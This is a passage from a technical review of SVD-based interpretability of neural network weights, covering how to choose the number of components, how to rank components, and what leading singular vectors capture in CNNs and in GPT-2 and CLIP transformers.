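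W(g ⊙ x̃ + β) + b = (W diag(g)) x̃ + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The gains therefore rescale the columns of W, and the offsets become part of the bias. *From Weights to Concepts* folds in these learned parameters before computing the SVD. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so W can absorb that step too.

Dividing by the standard deviation is different because the divisor varies from token to token. The division scales all of a token's coordinates by the same factor, so it preserves their ratios but not their sizes. Two tokens can be compared fairly only if the projection uses both vectors from before this division or both from after it.

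Folding can change the directions considerably. A neuron with weights (1, 1) reads along (0.71, 0.71), but gains of 3 and 1 make the folded weights (3, 1) and the direction (0.95, 0.32). The folded weights are the right ones for comparing what one head writes with what a later head reads, because the writing happens before the normalisation. *Measuring Affinity* reports that such preprocessing substantially changes an established score for how strongly two heads interact. A study that compares singular vectors across layers should therefore state whether it folded the normalisation in.

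Convolutional networks often use batch normalisation. After training, it uses fixed averages, so it can be folded exactly into the filters and biases.

### Choosing a token

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, much as a convolution applies the same filters to every patch, so each layer yields one encoding per token. ViT-B16 has 197 tokens: 196 image patches and a class token that gathers information for the final decision.

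The class token is a natural choice for an image classifier. *From Weights to Concepts* follows it through CLIP because the final image representation comes from it. In a language model that predicts the next word, the last token plays the same role. But a single token can miss information held in other tokens, especially in early layers, before attention has moved that information into it. Averaging over all the tokens instead discards their arrangement and lets opposite signals cancel, as averaging over patches does.

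Manovi lists input sizes of 768 and 3,072 for the MLP layers of ViT-B16. These are the lengths of a single token's input vectors, although an average over tokens would have the same length. The network's final layer uses only the class token.

The table lists the matrix for each type of layer and the meaning of its coordinates.

| Layer | Matrix | What the coordinates describe |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | W | The whole incoming activation, along each input direction |
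| Convolution, flattened | d × ck², one row per filter | A local pattern, with one coordinate per patch |
| Convolution, Toeplitz | One row per output number, one column per input number | A pattern across the whole image, at a fixed position |
| MLP, first matrix | W_in | What the MLP reads from one token |
| MLP, second matrix | W_out | Combinations of hidden neurons, after the nonlinearity |
| Attention, OV | W_O W_V | What a source token has available for the head to copy |
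| Attention, QK | W_Qᵀ W_K | How a token matches others, with separate coordinates for receiving and for being a source |

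## Choosing how many components to keep

After choosing a matrix, the user chooses κ, the number of components in the encoding. A smaller κ gives an encoding that takes less space to store and is easier to cluster, but it loses more of what the layer does. The singular values, by which the SVD sorts the components, are an obvious but incomplete guide to choosing κ. They measure how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, but not how far real activations extend along it.

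### The Eckart–Young theorem

Let W_κ be the matrix made of the first κ components of W. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank κ or lower is closer to W. If we measure distance by adding up the squared differences between entries, then

‖W − W_κ‖² = σ²_{κ+1} + σ²_{κ+2} + …

W_κ is also the best choice under every other measure of distance that stays the same when the input and output are rotated. One such measure, the largest factor by which W − W_κ stretches any input, equals σ_{κ+1}. The squared error in the layer's output for an input x is therefore at most σ²_{κ+1}‖x‖².

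This bound is often of little use because it depends on the length of the input, not the output. A layer can shrink an input so much that an error within the bound is as large as the output itself. In the first worked example, keeping one component reduced the output for (3, −3, 5) from (0, 6) to zero, a squared error of 36, which is well within the bound of 86.

The theorem also does not specify how to choose κ. As Manovi notes, truncation is optimal even when all the singular values are nearly equal, but then no small group of components dominates the matrix. She adds that in tasks such as anomaly detection, the useful information may lie in the directions with small singular values.

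### The error in the output

The components contribute perpendicular pieces of the output, so the squared error for a single input is a sum over the dropped components:

Σ_{i>κ} σᵢ²(vᵢ · x)²

Averaging over many inputs replaces (vᵢ · x)² with its mean, E[(vᵢ · x)²]. If the encoding includes the biases, the same formulas hold with [x; 1] in place of x and the components of A in place of those of W.

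The average error equals the Eckart–Young sum only if E[(vᵢ · x)²] is 1 for every dropped direction. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) make an assumption of this kind when they derive the corevector in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They look for the κ numbers from which a second matrix can best reconstruct the layer's output, averaging the error over random inputs with zero mean and unit variance. This turns the task into approximating A if the entries of x are also uncorrelated. The appended 1 causes no problem, since its square is always 1.

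Real activations rarely meet these conditions. After a ReLU, no entry is negative, so an entry has a mean of zero only if its neuron is never active. Entries also tend to vary together, because many neurons respond to the same features of an image.

A layer with two inputs shows how much this can matter. Let W = diag(3, 1), which multiplies the first input by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the inputs have zero mean and variances of 0.01 and 4, respectively. The "output energy" in the table is the average squared length of the output.

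| Component | σ² | Share of Σσ² | E[(v · x)²] | σ²E[(v · x)²] | Share of output energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 4 | 4 | 98% |

Keeping only the first component loses 98% of the output energy, even though that component accounts for 90% of the weight matrix as measured by its singular value. This happens because the activations hardly vary in the direction that the layer amplifies most.

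### Ranking components by what they contribute

Ranking the components by σᵢ²E[(vᵢ · x)²] instead of σᵢ fixes this. It requires running a sample of inputs through the network and averaging the squared coordinates. The errors from dropped components add up, so keeping the κ components with the highest scores gives the smallest average output error of any choice of κ singular directions. Directions fitted to the activations themselves can give a smaller error. In the example, the second component now comes first, and an encoding of length one keeps 98% of the output energy.

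This ranking requires computing more than the first κ components of the SVD. An algorithm that finds only the 50 largest singular values will miss a direction with a small singular value, even if the activations along it are very large.

A coordinate can also score highly because it is large but nearly constant, which is common when the decomposition includes the biases. Such a coordinate affects the output but does little to distinguish inputs, so σᵢ² times the variance of vᵢ · x is a better score if the encodings are for clustering. The constant part of the output only needs to be stored once.

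Both scores depend on the data used to compute them, so ranking components on ordinary images may discard one that matters only for unusual images.

Choosing κ for a small output error can discard information that other tasks need. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür et al., 2025) uses the SVD of a classifier's last weight matrix to split the incoming activation into a "decisive" part, which contributes most to the output, and an "insignificant" part, which contributes least. The insignificant part separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the whole activation does. Zöngür et al. attribute this to the training objective, which leaves the insignificant directions largely unaffected. A κ that is ideal for reproducing a classifier's decisions may therefore be too small for detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, when inputs differ only slightly from the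 training data, some detection methods work better with the decisive part alone.

### Using the spectrum or the class labels

The simplest criterion in use is the share of spectral energy, which is the sum of the κ largest σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the σᵢ². The denominator equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so computing the share doesn't require a full SVD. A user can keep enough components to reach a chosen percentage, or look for a point where the singular values level off.

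Barrancos (2025), in *Explaining Image Classification by Monitoring Layers activity*, took the second approach with MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. One of its layers has a 47,040 × 7,840 Toeplitz matrix, which makes a full decomposition very computationally demanding. Barrancos kept 300 components for most layers. For two layers, plotting 1,000 singular values instead of 300 barely changed the shape of the curves, and Barrancos concluded that the later components add little.

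This is weak evidence for 300, because thousands of small terms can add up. If all 7,840 singular values were equal, the first 300 would hold less than 4% of the spectral energy. In one of the two layers, the values fell slowly, almost in a straight line. The matrix contains weights and biases, so its singular values measure amplification, which can differ greatly from the variance in the activations, as the diag(3, 1) example shows. A steep curve therefore doesn't by itself show that most of that variance lies along a few directions, as Barrancos takes it to.

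Manovi instead chose κ for a layer near the output by checking whether the encodings still group images by class. She clustered the encodings and compared the clusters with the class labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on pairs of images. Let S be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a class, S₁ the number that share a class, S₂ the number that share a cluster, and P the number of all pairs. Then

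ARI = (S − E) / (½(S₁ + S₂) − E), where E = S₁S₂ / P

E is the value of S expected by chance, given the sizes of the classes and clusters. The index is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

For example, suppose that one cluster contains images of three cats and a dog, and the other contains images of two dogs. Then S = 4, S₁ = 6, S₂ = 7 and P = 15, so E = 2.8 and the ARI is 1.2 / 3.7 ≈ 0.32, even though only one of the six images is misplaced.

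Manovi looked for the smallest κ that preserved the class structure of the original activations. The method needs labels only to choose κ. It assumes that good clusters should match classes, which is reasonable just before the output. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so a low ARI there wouldn't show that the encoding is poor.

### Nine components for ten classes

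Another criterion is how truncation affects the network's decisions. The user replaces the layer's matrix with its rank-κ version, runs the modified network and measures its accuracy. This accounts for the nonlinearity and the later layers, which the output-error formula ignores. A large error in the layer's output may be harmless if a ReLU sets the affected entries to zero, while a small error may change the prediction if the top two classes have similar scores.

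Manovi reports this test for the second-to-last layer of VGG8b, a small relative of VGG16 with six convolutional and two dense layers. Keeping nine components reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% on both CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), a result she credits to the 2024 paper by Manovi and colleagues. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) levelled off at nine or ten components for all three clustering methods she tried.

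Both datasets have ten classes, which may explain the number nine. Ten points always lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane. So if the layer mainly has to move images towards one of ten class averages, nine directions are enough to describe the differences between those averages. The final probabilities also depend on only nine differences between the ten scores, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

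This argument shows that nine dimensions can be enough, but not that they are necessary. Ten class averages spaced around a circle need only two dimensions, and a linear classifier can still separate them. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the nine most amplified directions are the ones that distinguish the classes; the substitution test provides evidence for that. Two datasets with ten classes each can't show whether κ would grow with the number of classes.

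Accuracy can also understate how much truncation changes the network's decisions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a 0.1% loss in accuracy means a net loss of ten correct answers. The truncated network could change many more decisions than that if it corrected about as many errors as it introduced. Counting the images on which the original and truncated networks disagree would be a stricter test.

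Manovi's figures for the size of the original layer also conflict. She describes the nine singular vectors as "out of 1024", but her architecture table gives the layer 4,096 inputs and 512 outputs, so it can have at most 512 non-zero singular values. The figure of 1,024 matches the original VGG8B network in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals* (Nøkland and Eidnes, 2019), whose second-to-last layer has 1,024 outputs. Its first convolutional layer also has 128 filters, compared with 64 in Manovi's table. It is unclear which network produced the result. Nine components are 0.9% of 1,024 or 1.8% of 512, so the reduction is large in either case.

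### Choosing κ for earlier layers

For networks with many encoded layers, Manovi uses two other criteria. Both rely on the labels of the training images in each cluster to estimate how likely a new image in that cluster is to belong to each class.

The first criterion asks whether an encoding helps to identify doubtful predictions. Manovi scores each image either by the share of the most common class in its cluster or by the entropy of the class shares, which is high when the cluster mixes many classes. She then rejects the network's predictions for images with poor scores. A combination of κ and number of clusters qualifies if the network's accuracy on the remaining images improves by a set margin, and the best combination is the one that rejects the fewest images. (Manovi writes the rule as accepting scores above a threshold in both cases, but for entropy it has to be the reverse.)

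The table gives her results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with K-means clustering.

| Layer | κ using class share | Images rejected | κ using entropy | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv5_1 | 256 | 44% | 512 | 39% |
| Conv5_2 | 128 | 32% | 128 | 31% |
| Conv5_3 | 300 | 25% | 256 | 23% |
| FC1 | 32 | 11% | 32 | 10% |
| FC2 | 64 | 7% | 256 | 7% |

Fewer images need to be rejected at layers closer to the output, as one would expect if their clusters match the classes better. But the results give little indication of the best κ. For FC2, 64 and 256 components lead to almost the same rejection rate, so a wide range of values may work about equally well.

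The second criterion counts how often the correct class is among the k classes that the cluster-based estimate ranks highest. (This k is unrelated to κ.) Capelli and colleagues use the top three for every layer in their 2025 paper. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, random guessing would succeed 3% of the time. Manovi describes a variant with a larger k for early layers, where the evidence for any one class is weaker. An automated search chose κ and the number of clusters together, with these results for VGG16 on CIFAR-100:

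| Layers | κ |
|---|---|
| Conv1_2, Conv2_2 | 500, 479 |
| Conv3_2, Conv3_3 | 442, 496 |
| Conv4_1, Conv4_2, Conv4_3 | 356, 499, 489 |
| Conv5_1, Conv5_2, Conv5_3 | 323, 351, 377 |
| FC1, FC2, FC3 | 50, 53, 51 |

Manovi describes a gradual decline in the number of components kept through the convolutional layers, from about 500 to about 350, followed by a drop to about 50 in the dense layers. She attributes this pattern to the later layers' smaller inputs and more abstract features. The decline through the convolutional layers is uneven, since Conv4_2 and Conv4_3 keep almost as many components as Conv1_2. The drop at the first dense layer, FC1, is much clearer. Its input is a quarter as long as Conv5_3's, but its κ is less than a seventh as large.

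For the two MLP matrices in each block of ViT-B16, the search chose these values, with the blocks numbered from 0:

| Block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ, first matrix | 448 | 52 | 390 | 100 | 156 | 174 | 254 | 253 | 376 | 500 | 258 | 378 |
| κ, second matrix | 54 | 83 | 469 | 333 | 405 | 398 | 410 | 479 | 346 | 441 | 403 | 153 |

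The final classification layer has a κ of 52. The second matrix needs more components than the first in eight of the 12 blocks, with an average of 331 compared with 278. Manovi concludes that the second matrix generally needs more because its input has 3,072 numbers instead of 768. But if each matrix were equally likely to need more, the second would need more in at least eight of 12 blocks about 19% of the time, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The explanation is also doubtful, because the two matrices have nearly the same maximum number of non-zero singular values (769 for the first, counting the bias column, and 768 for the second).

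All 38 values of κ for the two networks lie between 50 and 500, and three are exactly 50 or 500. This suggests that the search only covered that range. If so, the best κ could be below 50 for the dense layers of VGG16 and above 500 for some convolutional layers. The rejection criterion selected values outside the range, 32 for FC1 and 512 for Conv5_1, although for a dataset with fewer classes.

The class-counting argument allows up to 99 dimensions for CIFAR-100, but VGG16's last layer has a κ of only 51. The value can be below that limit because placing the correct class in the top three is easier than reproducing the network's decision, and a shorter encoding is easier to cluster.

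### Signs of a wrong κ

If κ is too small, inputs that the layer maps to different outputs receive nearly the same encoding. Their clusters merge, the ARI falls, and the network loses accuracy when the truncated matrix replaces the original. The output error shows the problem most directly, especially when measured separately for each class. A rare class may depend on a component that contributes little on average, so the overall error can be small even though the encoding no longer distinguishes that class.

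A κ that is too large is harder to notice, because the output error can only fall as κ grows and accuracy after substitution usually levels off. The problems appear in the clustering, where K-means on standardised coordinates gives each retained component equal weight, however unimportant it is. The ARI may then stop rising or start to fall.

Fitting a Gaussian mixture also requires estimating a covariance matrix for each cluster. In 500 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 125,250 distinct entries, but Manovi's settings for Conv1_2 divide 40,000 training images among 1,360 clusters, or about 29 per cluster. At most, 29 images are enough to estimate a cluster's spread in 28 directions, so the estimates for the other 472 depend on whatever simplification or correction the software applies. Even FC1, with 50 dimensions, has only about 23 images per cluster.

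If repeated fits from different starting points put the same images in different clusters, κ or the number of clusters is probably too large for the available data. Testing on held-out images also helps, since an oversized encoding can produce clusters that match the training labels well but classify new images poorly.

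## What the leading components capture in image classifiers

The SVD does not guarantee that each coordinate of an encoding measures something recognisable, such as whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle, so the coordinates may be hard to interpret. The main reason to expect meaning in the leading components is the way training changes the weights.

### How training strengthens some directions

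In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues worked out this process exactly for a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. They call each component of the correlations between the training inputs and the correct outputs a mode, and its singular value s measures the mode's strength. If the weights start out small and random, the network learns each mode in a time of about

t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

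where ε is the mode's initial strength in the network and τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.01, a mode of strength 2 takes 2.65τ and a mode of strength 1 takes 4.61τ, so the stronger mode comes first. A network with only one weight matrix learns the two at about the same time (5.30τ and 4.61τ).

In hierarchical data, broad distinctions form stronger modes than fine ones, so the network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. The right singular vectors of the first weight matrix are the input directions of these modes, and its singular values are the square roots of the mode strengths learned so far. The leading components of a layer in this model therefore represent the broadest distinctions in the data.

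The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and no nonlinearity, so it applies to image classifiers only by analogy, but some of its predictions hold more widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks weight matrices in several architectures and shows that the top singular values grow disproportionately during training. In a fully trained digit classifier with 64 hidden neurons, *HalfNet* (2026) finds 60% of the first layer's spectral energy in nine directions and 80% in 17. If the energy were spread evenly, those shares would take 39 and 52 directions. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trains ReLU networks on functions that depend on only a few input directions. The first layer's singular values come to match this low-rank structure, and the match improves with more training data.

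These results describe the singular values more than what the directions mean. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that early in training, when the weights start out very small, each layer strengthens the input directions along which the squared coordinate correlates most with the label.

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) studies the end of training instead. In its simplified linear model, all activations from one class collapse onto the class average, and these averages fully determine the weights. The averages are perpendicular and equally long at every layer, so a layer that maps each average to the next layer's average has equal non-zero singular values, one for each class. Because these values are equal, the SVD determines only the space that the averages span. The leading components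 together can therefore separate the classes perfectly even if no single component corresponds to a class.

### What passes through the ReLU

A large component might still have little effect if the ReLU after the weight matrix removes it. Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, study this by extending singular values to a whole layer without biases. Their k-th ReLU singular value is the smallest worst-case error from replacing the weight matrix W with a matrix L of rank k or lower:

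sₖ = min over L of max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1 of ‖ReLU(Wx) − ReLU(Lx)‖

They prove that sₖ is at most σₖ₊₁, the largest singular value that a rank-k truncation drops. The proof uses the fact that applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart. The worst-case error of a low-rank approximation is therefore no larger after the ReLU than before it. For small random layers, their numerical bounds on the ReLU singular values were well below the ordinary singular values, especially for the leading ones.

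Praggastis and colleagues cite this paper as showing that only activations aligned with the leading singular vectors persist past the ReLU, a stronger claim than the paper proves. The two-neuron layer from the first worked example is a counterexample. For the input (−1, −3, 5), the ReLU changes the layer's output from (−8, 2) to (0, 2), removing the leading component and keeping the weaker one.

Dittmer and colleagues make a more cautious claim about trained networks, an "observational hypothesis" that only a few of an input's correlations with the singular vectors matter greatly to a layer's output. They also found that correctly classified inputs usually spread more widely inside the network than misclassified ones. They suggest that some errors occur because an input lacks a strong correlation with any leading singular vector that the ReLU lets through.

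To test the idea, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on CIFAR-10 and removed its components one at a time. At each step they removed the smallest component from whichever layer could lose it with the least damage, and they retrained the network at intervals. Accuracy started at about 52% and fell permanently below 50% only after the three layers had shrunk to ranks of 18, 8 and 6. Retraining may have moved useful information into the surviving components, so this doesn't show that the original network could do without the others. Meller and Berkouk report more direct evidence from a small digit classifier, where removing the components with low singular values changed accuracy by no more than the usual fluctuations of about 1%.

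Both experiments suggest that small networks rely mostly on the leading components. This doesn't tell us whether people can recognise what those components respond to.

### Linking components to classes

Praggastis and colleagues propose a way to find out, which starts from each component's average signal over the patches of an image. For one layer, the steps are:

1. Compute the average signal of every component for a sample of images.
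2. Choose a threshold for the layer, such as the value that 85% of these signals fall below. A component is significant for an image if its signal exceeds the threshold.
3. Call a component significant for a class if it is significant for a large enough share of the class's images. The share must be over half, and most of their examples use 75%.
4. Record the results in a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join any number of nodes. Each component is a node, and each class is an edge that joins all the components significant for it.
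5. Group the components that are significant for exactly the same classes. One group is more general than another if it covers all of the other group's classes and at least one more.

Suppose that component 1 is significant for cats, dogs and trucks, components 2 and 5 for cats and dogs, component 3 for trucks, and component 4 for cats. Component 1 is then the most general and has two branches below it. One branch contains components 2 and 5 as a group, with component 4 below them, and the other contains only component 3. This order depends on which classes each component is significant for, and it need not match the order of the singular values.

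The hypergraph shows which classes a component responds to, but not which visual feature. To find the feature, Praggastis and colleagues optimise an artificial image to maximise the component's total signal, under constraints that keep the image effective when it is slightly transformed. Because this total, like the average, does not show where a signal is concentrated, they also look at the real images with the strongest signals and map where in each image the signal occurs.

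### What the components showed

The first example is a small network for MNIST's handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two dense layers. The analysis used 50 test images of each digit. In the second convolutional layer, ten components passed the thresholds and fell into four groups. The most general group was significant for all ten digits.

Two of the other groups responded differently to the background. One contained component 14, which responded to large black regions, and component 7, which responded most strongly to black just to the left of a white stroke. The other contained only component 15, which responded more strongly to images with narrow black bands around the edges and more white. Praggastis and colleagues conclude that this part of the hierarchy separates digits partly by how much of the image is background.

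In the first dense layer, the optimised images for the two leading components contained recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight. *DeepDataProfiler* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a report on the wider project, gives the two components' singular values as 5.27 and 4.96. The same hierarchy includes components with singular values as low as 1.6, so the components that distinguish digits are not all among the strongest.

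The VGG16 examples are closer to everyday concepts. In the seventh convolutional layer of a version trained on CIFAR-10, the optimised images had softer edges for components linked to living things than for those linked to vehicles. In the eleventh layer of a version trained on ImageNet, one component was significant for two different pictures of dogs.

The project report also describes a practical use of the decomposition, which exposed a weakness in a classifier. The network had learned to use electron microscope images to identify how a nuclear material was made. One component helped to single out a particular route to uranium dioxide, but it responded to the empty space in those images rather than to a property of the material itself. Praggastis and colleagues note that real-world samples would probably be more dispersed, which would make this signal useless.

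This is early work, based on a small number of examples that the researchers interpreted themselves. The hierarchy also depends on thresholds they chose separately for each layer. In a stronger test, people would describe the images without knowing whether each came from a singular vector, a neuron or a random direction.

In VGG networks trained on ImageNet, Meller and Berkouk compared the output directions of each layer's components with the input directions of the next layer's components. The leading components of successive layers lined up, forming a chain they call a "super-feature". Maps of its activity in VGG16 traced the outline of the main object in a picture.

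They checked this on 1,000 images, one per class, using the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. In the sixth layer, the leading component's maps resembled the filter's output far more than the maps of any other component in the top 100 did. This component has a clear visual meaning because it responds to outlines in general, but it does not identify a class.

More recent studies of vision models also use singular directions, though not always for interpretation. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) extracts the leading component of selected layers at several points in training, as part of a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* assigns names to singular vectors in CLIP's attention heads.

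### Components that are nearly constant

A leading component may also reflect something that all inputs share. In Saxe and colleagues' example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the first input direction has the same value for all four items, and the second separates animals from plants.

Something similar can happen in a layer that follows a ReLU. Its incoming activations have no negative entries, so their average μ is often large. For a single training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. Splitting x into μ and the deviation x − μ gives

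δxᵀ = δμᵀ + δ(x − μ)ᵀ

The first term has the same input direction, μ, for every image. Unless the error signals cancel on average, these terms add up over many updates and can turn the leading right singular vector towards μ. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a related effect for the Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients of a network's output. In a two-layer network, this matrix has a dominant eigenvector along the average gradient because ReLU activations are positive. If the decomposition includes the biases, a large bias vector can also produce a nearly constant leading coordinate, as described earlier.

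Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) found in *SINDER* that DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, produces abnormally long vectors for some image patches. Their average length is 434, compared with 58 for normal patches. These long vectors point in almost the same direction whatever the image shows, and their average directions in different images are only 5.5 degrees apart.

Wang and colleagues predicted this direction from the weights alone. They approximated each layer by a matrix, multiplied the matrices together and took the leading left singular vector of the product. In the later layers, this vector was very close to the direction of the abnormal vectors. The result shows that the most amplified direction can carry almost no information about the image, but the product covers many layers, and the leading component of a single weight matrix may behave differently.

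A simple check is to compute each coordinate for a varied set of images and compare its mean with its standard deviation. The table gives made-up coordinates for two components and four images.

| Component | σ | Cat | Dog | Truck | Plane | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 2.55 |

Multiplying by the singular values gives component 1 a signal of about 30 for every image. Component 2 has signals of 6, 4, −4 and −6. With a threshold of 3, component 1 is significant for all four images, and component 2 only for the two animals. Subtracting the mean first reduces the signals of component 1 to at most 0.6, so it is no longer significant for any image.

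The most general group in the MNIST network, which was significant for all ten digits, could be a case of this kind, or it could respond to a real feature that all digits share, such as a pen stroke. Measuring how much its coordinates vary between images and between patches of the same image would help distinguish these explanations.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem in a different method for finding directions. Directions that align strongly with the average activation respond to every input, so they don't distinguish one input from another.

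A component's coordinate might vary across images only because it follows their brightness, so variation alone doesn't show that the component represents a concept. Comparing the variance between class averages with the total variance shows whether the component separates classes. A nearly constant component can also matter, because it acts like an extra bias that affects which neurons the ReLU sets to zero. A sudden change in its coordinate may indicate an unusual input.

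### Are neurons easier to interpret?

Singular vectors usually combine many neurons, and there is evidence that such combinations are harder to interpret than individual neurons. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared the channels of convolutional layers, which they call units, with 1,197 labelled visual concepts. For each unit, they marked the image regions with the top 0.5% of its activations and measured how much these overlapped with regions that people had labelled as, say, a dog or a wheel. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area.

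They applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Then they multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation matrix, so that each new direction mixed all the units, and repeated the test. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

The rotation had not destroyed any information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated output and 51.9% with the original. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the test, considered two hypotheses, that any direction is about as interpretable as a neuron or that training aligns concepts with individual neurons. The test result favours the second.

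Praggastis and colleagues accept that this makes sense, because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. They reply that singular vectors differ from random directions because training determines which directions a layer amplifies, and they argue that a feature must be amplified to survive as it passes through the network. They also object to starting from a fixed list of human concepts, since a network may use legitimate features that nobody thought to include. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if it detects a concept missing from their dataset.

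The reply is reasonable, because a result for random rotations does not settle how singular vectors would perform, but it relies on an argument about what training should do. The concept test could check it directly. For AlexNet, one would flatten the last convolutional layer's weights into a matrix and use its 256 left singular vectors in place of the random rotation. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so each one would need testing in both directions, and a random rotation would need the same treatment for comparison. If the singular vectors matched about as many concepts as the neurons do, the objection would be much weaker. If they did no better than random directions, the leading components could still provide a compact encoding, but labels for individual components would be hard to justify.

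## What the leading components capture in transformers

Interpreting neurons instead of directions is harder to justify for a transformer's residual stream than for an image classifier, because no function like ReLU acts directly on the stream. A language model's last step also provides a way to name directions in the stream, because it turns a residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

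### Reading components through the vocabulary

This last step multiplies the residual stream vector x by an unembedding matrix, which has one row eₜ for each token t. The token's score is eₜ · x. Replacing x with a singular vector ranks the whole vocabulary, and the top tokens roughly describe the vector's direction. The method works for any direction that a head or an MLP reads from or writes to the residual stream.

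In 2022, Millidge and Black described the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights using the weights alone. In GPT2-medium, which has 24 blocks, many heads had a broad theme, with different components covering different parts of it. The theme of one head in a late layer was writing and media. The top tokens of its second component concerned writing, those of the third and fourth concerned recordings, and those of the seventh concerned social media. Another head's theme was places. Some singular vectors had opposite topics at their two ends, such as fire and ice. The first component usually had no topic, and the top tokens at its two ends were the most and least frequent ones. In early layers, more components matched punctuation, word fragments or parts of speech.

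To estimate how common such themes are, Millidge and Black hand-labelled 40 components of the first MLP matrix in every block. They counted a component as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Few components in the first blocks met this standard, but most in the later blocks did. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 components of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. About 70–80% of the labels passed overall, and the rate rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones. Random matrices produced no themes.

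When components were labeled by hand, the first one and the much later ones were the hardest to interpret, but GPT-3's labels showed no such trend. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for unrelated words, and the second prompt only partly corrected this, so the automated percentages are probably too high.

Millidge and Black also removed single components from the model by subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from a matrix, which leaves the other components unchanged. Removing a "fire" component from one head lowered the probability of "fire" after a prompt that called for it, and lowered it more than removing other components did. Removing an "ice" component raised the probability of "fire". This is better evidence than the token lists because it shows that the component affects the output on real text in the expected direction. But removing a single component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour,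 probably because many heads and MLPs contribute to the same prediction.

Early readers pointed out that many singular values in the OV matrices were close together, so individual vectors could be arbitrary mixtures of one another. They also noted that the SVD returns at most 64 directions for a head of this size, all perpendicular, while the model may use many more features that are not perpendicular. One reader proposed removing all the uninterpretable components, and then all the interpretable ones, to test whether the components with readable token lists are the ones the model needs.

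The approach is still in use. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) cites Millidge and Black alongside a 2026 conference paper by Xue and Andrzejak, *SVD as a fast interpretability method for transformers*.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

One problem with ranking tokens by eₜ · v is that the score depends on the length of eₜ as well as its direction. Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6), the vector for "the" is (3, 0), and the vector for "snow" is (0.9, 0.7). The scores are 2.4 and 1.14, so "the" ranks first, although "snow" points in almost the same direction as v.

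*Measuring Affinity* corrects for this by subtracting the average token vector from each eₜ and scaling the result to length one. The paper reports that the scaling reduces the influence of tokens that are hard to interpret. It also projects each token vector onto the whole 64-dimensional space that a head reads from or writes to, and ranks tokens by the length of the projection. This ranking doesn't change when singular vectors with nearly equal singular values mix, because the space they span stays the same. However, a single list then has to describe everything the head does. Like Millidge and Black's descriptions, this ranking uses only the weights.

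A short list of top tokens can also miss most of a direction. When Millidge and Black turned a component's top tokens back into a vector, that vector's cosine similarity to the original (their dot product after scaling both to length one) was only about 0.5. It therefore accounts for 0.5², or about 25%, of the original's squared length. The rest could contain a second topic or something that no token expresses.

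The unembedding matrix is also meant to be applied to the residual stream at the end of the network. Earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions. If so, a meaningful component in those layers would produce an unreadable list of tokens. The low share of readable components in early blocks could therefore reflect a limit of the method, the content of those blocks, or both.

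Some functions have no natural description in words. For example, a head that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one can work the same way for any token. Millidge and Black had much less success interpreting QK matrices than OV and MLP matrices, and suggested that this kind of processing was the reason.

Finally, a token list made from the weights alone doesn't show whether any real input has a large coordinate along the direction.

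### Naming the components of CLIP's attention heads

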